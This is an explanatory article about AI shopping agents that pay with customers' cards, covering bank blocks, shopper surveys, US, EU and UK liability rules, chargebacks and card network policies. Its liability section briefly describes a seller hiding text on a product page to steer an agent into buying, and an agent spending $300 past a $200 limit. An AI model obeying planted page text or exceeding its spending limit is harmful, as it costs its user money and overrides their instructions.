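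There are reasonable objections to the block. Customers already decide which shops and subscription services to trust with their card numbers, and the block overrides that choice for agents. It could also give JPMorgan considerable power over which AI companies' agents can use its cards. A small developer may struggle to get the connection that a large technology firm can negotiate. A rule that admitted any agent with an enforced limit would address the security problem with less effect on competition.

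The banks whose cards agents already use may value the fees from those purchases, or may be less able than JPMorgan to recognise an agent. JPMorgan's block implies that it can recognise at least some. An agent that works inside the owner's browser, as Comet does, is probably harder to spot than one that pays from its provider's servers. The block may therefore stop agents that are easier to spot and miss others that carry the same risk.

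A bank may let an agent pay with a customer's card without accepting the risk. In late November, JPMorgan, Citi and Bank of America warned customers that they could be liable for an agent's mistakes, according to Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026).

An office should ask its card issuer whether it allows agents to make purchases, and in what form. Any backup card needs the same limits as the first.

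A company that owns several parts of the process needs fewer permissions. Amazon's automatic purchases at its own shop don't require another retailer to allow its software. In China, Alibaba has its own marketplaces and AI models, and its affiliate Ant Group runs the payment service Alipay. An Alibaba agent can therefore operate without the disputes that Perplexity and Meta have had with Amazon. Common ownership makes unattended payment easier to offer but removes some independent checks. AP2 has the shop check the items and a payment firm check the amount, so neither has to trust the other. The protection is weaker if both belong to the same group, which may also earn money from advertising the product.

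### What shoppers say they want

Sataua reports a survey of US and UK fashion shoppers, paid for by ACI Worldwide. Only 7% said they would let an AI assistant buy without approval under conditions set in advance. The table also includes two other findings, each from an organisation with its own interest in payments or AI.

| Who paid for or ran it | Who answered | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| ACI Worldwide, a payments company | US and UK fashion shoppers | 7% would let AI buy without approval |
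| PYMNTS Intelligence, the research arm of PYMNTS | Consumers asked about a $300 purchase | 52% want to choose how they pay when an agent reaches the checkout |
| Anthropic, which makes Claude | Employees whose agents had traded for them in Project Deal | 46% would pay for such a service |

Only 7% of shoppers chose unattended buying, even though the question allowed for conditions, which could have included a price limit and a list of shops. More than half said they were uncomfortable with AI buying for them at all. If the 7% were not among them, up to 43% of shoppers were neither uncomfortable nor ready to give up approval. Services such as Muse, which prepare the purchase and leave the last step to the user, suit that group well.

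The same shoppers were more interested in help with prices. Price-drop alerts and comparisons between retailers each interested 35% of them, compared with 18% for personalised suggestions. An alert gives the shopper much of the benefit of an automatic purchase, though it takes one more tap to buy.

Fashion is hard for an agent to buy because fit and taste matter and returns are a nuisance. Some people also enjoy making the purchase. Dan Coates, who manages products at ACI, told Sataua, "We want to be the ones to make that final click." Few people feel that way about printer paper, so the survey probably understates how many would let an agent reorder household or office supplies.

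PYMNTS's 52% figure is about choosing the card, so it is a good argument for letting people set a default card but weak evidence that they want to approve every purchase. A shopper may want to choose the card because one earns better rewards, and still be happy for the agent to choose the product. That shopper could pick the card in advance and leave the rest to the agent. The question also concerned a $300 order, much larger than the office's paper.

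Anthropic's 46% is the most favourable of the three figures and the least representative, since the participants were volunteers who worked for an AI company. But unlike the other respondents, they had used an agent to buy things. People may become more willing after agents buy small things for them successfully, although one bad purchase could easily make them less willing.

Use in late 2026 seems to match the surveys' general direction. In September, Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said the company was "seeing adoption for shopping", but that consumers weren't yet handing control of payments to autonomous agents, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026). Visa sells a service for agent payments and would benefit from appearing to lead a fast-growing market, which makes this admission more credible. Mastercard, which had just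 launched a card for agents, made a more optimistic forecast, telling Sataua that people's use of AI was "a matter of when, not if".

Many people have had little chance to let an agent pay, so low use doesn't prove that they are unwilling. ChatGPT users can't skip approval through the Visa service, which requires it. Muse users can't use the agent to shop at Amazon, and Chase customers can't simply give an agent their card number. Even if 7% of shoppers were ready to let an agent buy on its own, far fewer might be doing so.

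Mastercard's virtual card could provide better evidence than another survey, because its owners can choose whether an agent needs their approval for each purchase. If Mastercard published the share who turn approval off, and how many of them later turn it back on, the figures would show how people use that choice. These owners would still be unusual, since they had already chosen to get a card for an agent.

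## Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing?

A shopper deciding whether to turn approval off also needs to know who pays if the agent gets an order wrong. That depends on what went wrong, how the agent paid and which country's rules apply. Large banks have already warned customers that they might have to pay for an agent's mistakes.

Suppose the office manager also uses an agent at home, and it charges a $300 desk chair to the manager's personal credit card. The table shows four ways this could go wrong and who would probably bear the loss first in the US.

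| What went wrong | Who bears the loss first | What could move it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the request and bought a chair with arms instead of one without | The manager | A return policy, a misleading listing, or an issuer that covers agents' errors |
| The manager set a limit of $200 and the agent spent $300 | Probably the manager | Proof that the issuer or network had the limit and ignored it |
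| A fraudster took control of the agent and sent the chair to a stranger | The issuer, which may pass the loss to the shop | Evidence that the manager approved the order or received the chair |
| The chair never came | The shop | Proof of delivery |

### Credit cards

In the US, a credit cardholder owes at most $50 for "unauthorized use" under Regulation Z (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*). A charge is unauthorized only if someone other than the cardholder made it, that person had no actual, implied or apparent authority to use the card, and the cardholder got no benefit from it.

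State law decides what counts as authority. Broadly, actual authority is what the manager told the agent it could do, and implied authority covers whatever the task requires, such as paying for delivery. Apparent authority depends on what the manager's conduct leads the shop to believe. An agent with a $200 limit has no actual authority to spend $300, but if it is logged in to the manager's account and uses a saved card, the shop has good reason to think the manager authorized the order. The law firm Goodwin concludes in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) that apparent authority arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions.

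Under an official comment on a similar case, a cardholder who gives a card to a relative or coworker is liable if that person spends more than agreed, unless the cardholder had already told the issuer that the person could no longer use the card. If the same rule applies to an agent, the manager owes the full $300, not $50 or the $100 above the limit. Telling the issuer afterwards doesn't remove liability for the first order, but it should protect the manager if the agent buys a second chair.

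The manager has a stronger claim in the fraud case. Unauthorised use includes a charge initiated through fraud. When a person without authority orders online using only the card's details, the cardholder doesn't owe even the $50. The issuer has to prove that the charge was authorised. It can investigate by comparing the delivery address with the cardholder's home address, so a chair sent to a stranger supports the manager's claim.

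Prompt injection is a less clear case. A thief who steals the manager's password and orders a chair has plainly committed fraud. But suppose a seller hides text on a product page that makes the agent buy its overpriced chair. The agent had permission to buy a chair, the seller never touched the card, and the chair arrives at the manager's home. The issuer could compare this to a person falling for a misleading advertisement. The manager would have a stronger claim after returning the chair, since keeping it looks like benefiting from the purchase.

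### Debit cards and the meaning of "person"

Debit cards instead come under Regulation E, which bases the customer's liability on how quickly they report the problem. According to eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, a customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of the loss owes at most $50. After that, the maximum rises to $500. If a thief spent $300 on the third day and the bank could show that a prompt report would have prevented it, the manager could owe all $300. A customer who ignores a statement for more than 60 days can also owe whatever the thief takes after that, with no fixed maximum.

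These limits cover only unauthorised transfers. BankersOnline's *Part 1005* reproduces the definition, which excludes a payment by "a person who was furnished the access device" by the consumer, unless the consumer has told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. An access device can be a card, a code or any other means of reaching the account. CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a person as a human being or an organisation, which doesn't seem to include software.

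If no person initiated the payment, it isn't an unauthorised transfer, because the main definition requires a payment "initiated by a person other than the consumer". So the manager wouldn't benefit, even though the exclusion shouldn't apply if the agent isn't a person.

| Who made the $300 payment? | Probable result under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| The manager, using the agent as a tool | The manager authorised it and pays |
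| The company that runs the agent, using card details the manager gave it | The exclusion applies, so the manager pays |
| The agent itself, which is not a "person" | The payment doesn't fit the definition, so the manager pays |
| The company, using a token the manager had limited to $200 | The manager can argue that they never gave access for a $300 payment |

The first reading resembles the Ninth Circuit's view of Perplexity's Assistant, though that case concerned a different law. The last reading is the manager's best argument, but no court seems to have ruled on it.

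Lawyers disagree about how settled this is. Goodwin considers it "largely settled" between customers and banks that a user who hands over credentials is responsible for what follows, unless the bank had notice to stop or broke its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) treats it as an open question whether giving an agent access triggers the exclusion. The Association's members are banks, which would benefit from Goodwin's answer, so its doubts deserve some weight. Goodwin is probably right about a customer who gives an agent a bare card number, but the answer is less certain for a token with a limit that the bank agreed to enforce.

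The law firm FBT Gibbons gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. Because the customer authorised the agent, the purchase may count as authorised even though the customer didn't want it.

Business purchases have less protection. Regulation E covers only accounts that people hold for personal or household purposes. Regulation Z's $50 limit protects a business with a credit card, but a business with ten or more employee cards can agree with the issuer to drop it. The rule refers to cards for employees, so it is unclear whether virtual cards for agents would count toward the ten. The office should check its card agreement for such a clause before it adds agents.

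### Is the order binding?

Apart from the card rules, the manager might tell the shop that no contract exists because no human agreed to buy this chair. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, makes this argument difficult. Under Section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program that acts independently, without review by an individual, and a shopping agent fits that description well.

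Under Section 10, an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent can cancel the transaction if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. The individual must report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. A shopper who typed 30 instead of 3 on a site with no review page could cancel the order if they met these conditions.

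The manager's case doesn't fit the rule well. The manager's own agent made the mistake, and the shop's checkout probably showed the order before payment, giving the agent a chance to correct it even though the manager never saw it. When the rule doesn't apply, section 10 leaves the matter to the parties' contract and the general law of mistake, which rarely helps a buyer if the seller had no reason to notice the mistake.

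Another part of section 10 could make signed mandates more useful. If two parties agree on a security procedure for detecting errors in their messages, and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. Suppose a shop agrees to check each order against the buyer's mandate but doesn't, and accepts an order for the wrong product. The manager could argue that the order isn't binding. This would be a new use of the rule, and a court might decide that the error was in the agent's choice, not the message.

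### How a chargeback works

Most people will ask their card issuer for a chargeback over a $300 chair rather than go to court. A chargeback reverses the payment under the card network's rules.

1. The manager complains to the issuer, which chooses a ground for the dispute, such as fraud or goods not received.
2. The network takes the $300 back from the shop's acquirer, which normally takes it from the shop.
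3. The shop accepts the loss or sends evidence. It has 30 days under Visa's rules and 45 under Mastercard's, according to the payments firm SeamlessChex.
4. If the two sides still disagree, the network can decide the case.

According to Chargeflow, which sells chargeback software to shops, cardholders usually have 120 days to dispute a charge, and Visa's fee for a ruling is $600. The fee is twice the price of the chair, so both sides have good reason to settle before a ruling.

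Non-delivery is the simplest of the four cases because it doesn't matter who placed the order. The shop has to show that the chair arrived. If the manager used a credit card, Regulation Z also lets them treat the missing chair as a billing error, or refuse to pay the issuer whatever they still owe on it. The right to refuse payment requires a genuine attempt to settle with the shop, a price above $50, and usually a sale in the cardholder's state or within 100 miles of their home. State law decides where an online sale took place.

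The manager has no obvious ground to dispute the charge for the chair with arms, because the shop sent what the agent ordered through the manager's account. According to the technology firm TinyFish, neither Visa's nor Mastercard's public dispute guide has a code for an agent's mistake. Regulation Z does let consumers dispute goods they did not accept, so refusing the chair at the door may give the manager a stronger case than assembling it first. Goodwin expects some shoppers to abuse this by claiming a failed delivery when they simply regret the purchase, leaving the shop to bear the loss.

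### Evidence from earlier orders

When a cardholder calls an online order fraudulent, the shop can respond with what Visa calls compelling evidence. Visa requires two earlier orders that the cardholder didn't dispute, each between 120 and 365 days old. At least two of the login, delivery address, device and IP address must match the disputed order, and one of the matches must be the device or IP address. If the evidence qualifies, the loss moves from the shop to the card issuer.

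This test assumes that a thief will use a different device from the customer, which may be wrong for an agent. If the manager's agent always shops from the same server, a fraudster who takes control of the agent will use that server and the manager's login, so both details will match. The shop could then win its dispute with the issuer, although the manager would still owe nothing under Regulation Z if the charge was unauthorised. Conversely, an agent that uses a different server for each order may leave an honest shop with no match.

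### Network rules for agents in 2026

Visa released its framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*). According to Goodwin, a company offering agent payments must register with the network, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match it, and keep records. FBT Gibbons adds that the agent must use the token Visa provides for it.

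TinyFish also quotes a clause in the rules that makes the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". This clause matters most when the agent buys the wrong chair or exceeds the $200 limit. It probably can't make a US consumer pay for real fraud, because Regulation Z lets an agreement reduce a cardholder's liability but not increase it, with an exception for larger businesses. Goodwin notes that a company that follows Visa's rules can still face a customer's claim that its agent exceeded its authority.

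Visa's rules require companies to keep order confirmations for 120 days, which is too short for some disputes. If the manager complains on day 120, the shop may have until day 150 to respond, and the confirmation could be gone by then. Earlier orders must be at least 120 days old to count as compelling evidence, so a shop that wants to use them should keep its records for at least a year, and preferably longer.

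Mastercard's public processing rules don't mention agents, according to FBT Gibbons. In September, Mastercard told Sataua that a purchase through its agent services would have the same protections as an ordinary card purchase. When asked who would be responsible for an incorrect, fraudulent or unauthorised purchase, the company pointed to Verifiable Intent, its system of signed records, but didn't say who. A signed record could prove that the manager's limit was $200 and the agent spent $300, but the parties would still need a rule for who pays. The payment processor Worldpay also regards the division of liability between shop, issuer and agent company as largely unresolved, except in straightforward fraud.

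American Express has made the clearest promise. In *The next generation of commerce* (April 2026), it says it will protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error. The agent must be registered and must have sent American Express the customer's authenticated instruction. Errors could include the wrong item, size, colour or shop, according to the Nilson Report (2026). The chair with arms would seem to qualify if the instruction specified a chair without them. However, American Express said the protection would come "in the future", and it hadn't yet finished its specifications for registering agents. Customers should confirm that the protection has started and covers their agent before relying on it.

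### The EU and the UK

European rules put more weight on how the customer approves a payment. Most online payments need strong customer authentication, which means proof of identity from two of three categories: something the customer knows (such as a password), something they have (a phone) and something they are (a fingerprint). The proof must also be linked to a specific amount and payee.

This is easy when the manager is present to approve the $300 chair, but harder when the manager is asleep and the agent chooses the shop and price. FBT Gibbons describes how the order can fail at checkout. The issuer's software detects a request from a data centre with no typing or screen movement, so it requires a code sent by text message, which the agent can't receive. In effect, the law imposes the approval step that many shoppers say they want.

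Visa uses passkeys, which let the customer approve a payment with a fingerprint or face scan. Visa says that each payment in its European programme was linked to a verified user and an explicit instruction, and that passkeys support compliance with the authentication rules. TinyFish reports that by July 2026 more than 30 European issuers had taken part in live purchases, but with only four merchants.

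In the UK, a payment is authorised if the customer consented in the form agreed with their bank or other payment provider (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026). Customers usually consent when they authenticate the payment, even if an AI system chose the goods and filled the basket. A manager who approves the $300 payment with a fingerprint is therefore normally bound by it, whatever limit they gave the agent. A manager who authenticated only an instruction to spend up to $200 could argue that they never consented to the $300 payment. The provider must prove that it authenticated the payment properly, and must provide evidence for any claim that the customer was grossly negligent. Giving an agent a banking password could make that claim easier to support, because customers must take reasonable steps to keep such details safe.

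For physical goods, consumer law may help more than payment law. In the EU and the UK, consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. A consumer who receives the wrong chair can return it and get the $300 back, though they may have to pay the return postage. The right doesn't cover some goods, including custom-made and perishable ones, so it wouldn't have helped with Operator's eggs. The US has no general federal equivalent, so an American buyer depends more on the shop's own policy.

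Upcoming rules don't yet settle who pays. In November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation, which expands refunds for customers deceived by someone posing as their bank. A customer whose agent was deceived is a different case. According to Chargeflow, no law in force in the US, the EU or the UK as of November 2026 was written for purchases by agents. Chargeflow expects the first to be the Digital Fairness Act, a proposed EU law.

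### How liability affects the controls

Whoever pays for a mistake has the best reason to prevent it. Suppose a company's agents place 100,000 orders a year at $300 each. At the 2% error rate and 60% loss assumed earlier, wrong orders cost $360,000 a year. A better check that catches half of the mistakes would save $180,000, so it would be worth having if it cost $100,000.

If customers bear the loss from wrong orders, a company that spends $100,000 on a check to prevent them saves nothing directly. It may still add the check to protect its reputation, but customers have trouble comparing agents' error rates. If the company has to refund wrong orders, the same check earns it $80,000 a year.

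In theory, a customer could sue the company to make it pay. Participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium doubted that many people would, given the legal costs and the arbitration clauses that stop customers from suing as a group. The company therefore has little reason to fear a lawsuit over one $300 chair. A regulator could have more effect. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests that state attorneys general might investigate whether agents' harmful mistakes amount to unfair or deceptive practices.

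If the agent company had to pay for everything, the manager could ask for "a nice chair", dislike the result and demand a refund. American Express covers an error only if there is an authenticated instruction to compare with the order, which is a sensible compromise. It gives the customer a reason to state the important requirements and the agent company a reason to record them.

Bits about Money's *One Regulation E, Two Very Different Regimes* describes how US rules deliberately placed the losses from stolen cards on banks. This probably encouraged banks to build fraud checks, but it also gives them a reason to refuse payments they can't assess, as JPMorgan has done with some agents.

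A shop that loses a sale to a dispute can also pay penalties if it has too many disputes. According to Chargeflow, since April 2026 Visa has flagged shops in most regions when their fraud reports and disputes reach both 1.5% of transactions and 1,500 a month, with a fee of $8 for each report or dispute. A large shop near those thresholds may block agents or insist on signed mandates. Goodwin notes that large shops can also use contracts to shift the risk of authorisation disputes to the agent company, while smaller shops have less bargaining power.

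Under current US rules, the manager has the strongest incentive to set a limit but may be unable to enforce it. If the card issuer enforces a $200 limit on a virtual card, it declines a $300 charge, and the manager doesn't have to argue about whether the agent had authority to make the purchase.
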